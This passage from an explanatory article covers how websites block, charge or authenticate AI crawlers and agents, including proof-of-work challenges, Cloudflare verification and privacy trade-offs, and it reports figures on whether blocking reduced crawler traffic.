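Journalists and watchdogs may need to avoid identifying themselves. Bailey and Vartanian give the example of a reporter investigating whether a technology company favours its own products. A company that recognises the reporter's crawler can show it different pages. They also mention disability advocates who scan a million websites for accessibility problems. Disabled people who use software to read or operate a page for them could be affected more directly if sites mistake that software for an unwanted bot. Proof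 of work adds delays on slow devices. Ars Technica reported in March 2025 that some phone users had waited up to two minutes for Anubis.

Small sites gain least from licensing. Cloudflare wrote in 2025 that negotiating individual deals was practically impossible without scale and bargaining power. Small sites can charge or block crawlers through Cloudflare, but then they depend on one company to decide which visitors count as bots.

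People who run open-source agents on their own computers are in a similar position. They can create a key, but they need a web address to publish it, and Cloudflare counts their traffic as verified only after they register. Meunier and Major also warn that a key tied to one person could let sites track that person, and prefer keys that represent a company or a role. A novice who runs an agent alone has neither and would have to give up some privacy or accept more challenges.

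Some engineers are trying to avoid this trade-off. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to admit and limit bots without linking a request to a particular sender. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and several browser makers are also developing a protocol to verify legitimate visits by people and agents. An anonymous limit would address excessive traffic more directly than identifying the sender does, but it would not help a publisher that objects to how a company uses its pages.

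### Whether unwanted traffic has fallen

Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said in July 2024 that blocking AI crawlers had cut traffic for its downloadable files by 75%, from about 800 to 200 gigabytes a day. It estimated that this saved up to $1,500 a month. Most of the reduction came from blocking crawlers that were easy to identify.

The GNOME software project reported in March 2025 that only 2,690 of 84,056 requests (3.2%) in one sample had passed Anubis. Some of the rest may have come from people who left or whose browsers couldn't run the test, but the large share that didn't pass suggests that Anubis stopped many bots. This effect may not last, since Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source software, said in August 2025 that AI crawlers had begun solving Anubis's challenges.

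Stack Overflow reported that some bots it had previously blocked stopped sending requests after it began replying with a price. The company gives no figures, and it helped to launch the product that sends these replies. Some of the bots may also have returned in disguise.

These measures do not seem to have reduced crawling across the web. According to a Cloudflare Radar analysis, AI bot traffic reached its highest daily level of early 2026 on February 9, although blocking rose throughout the quarter. Traffic might have grown faster without the blocks, and crawlers can repeat refused requests, which inflates both the traffic and block counts.

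A site can also lose readers by blocking crawlers. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman estimated in 2025 that large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human traffic. A publisher that blocks crawlers may no longer appear in AI products that would have sent it visitors.
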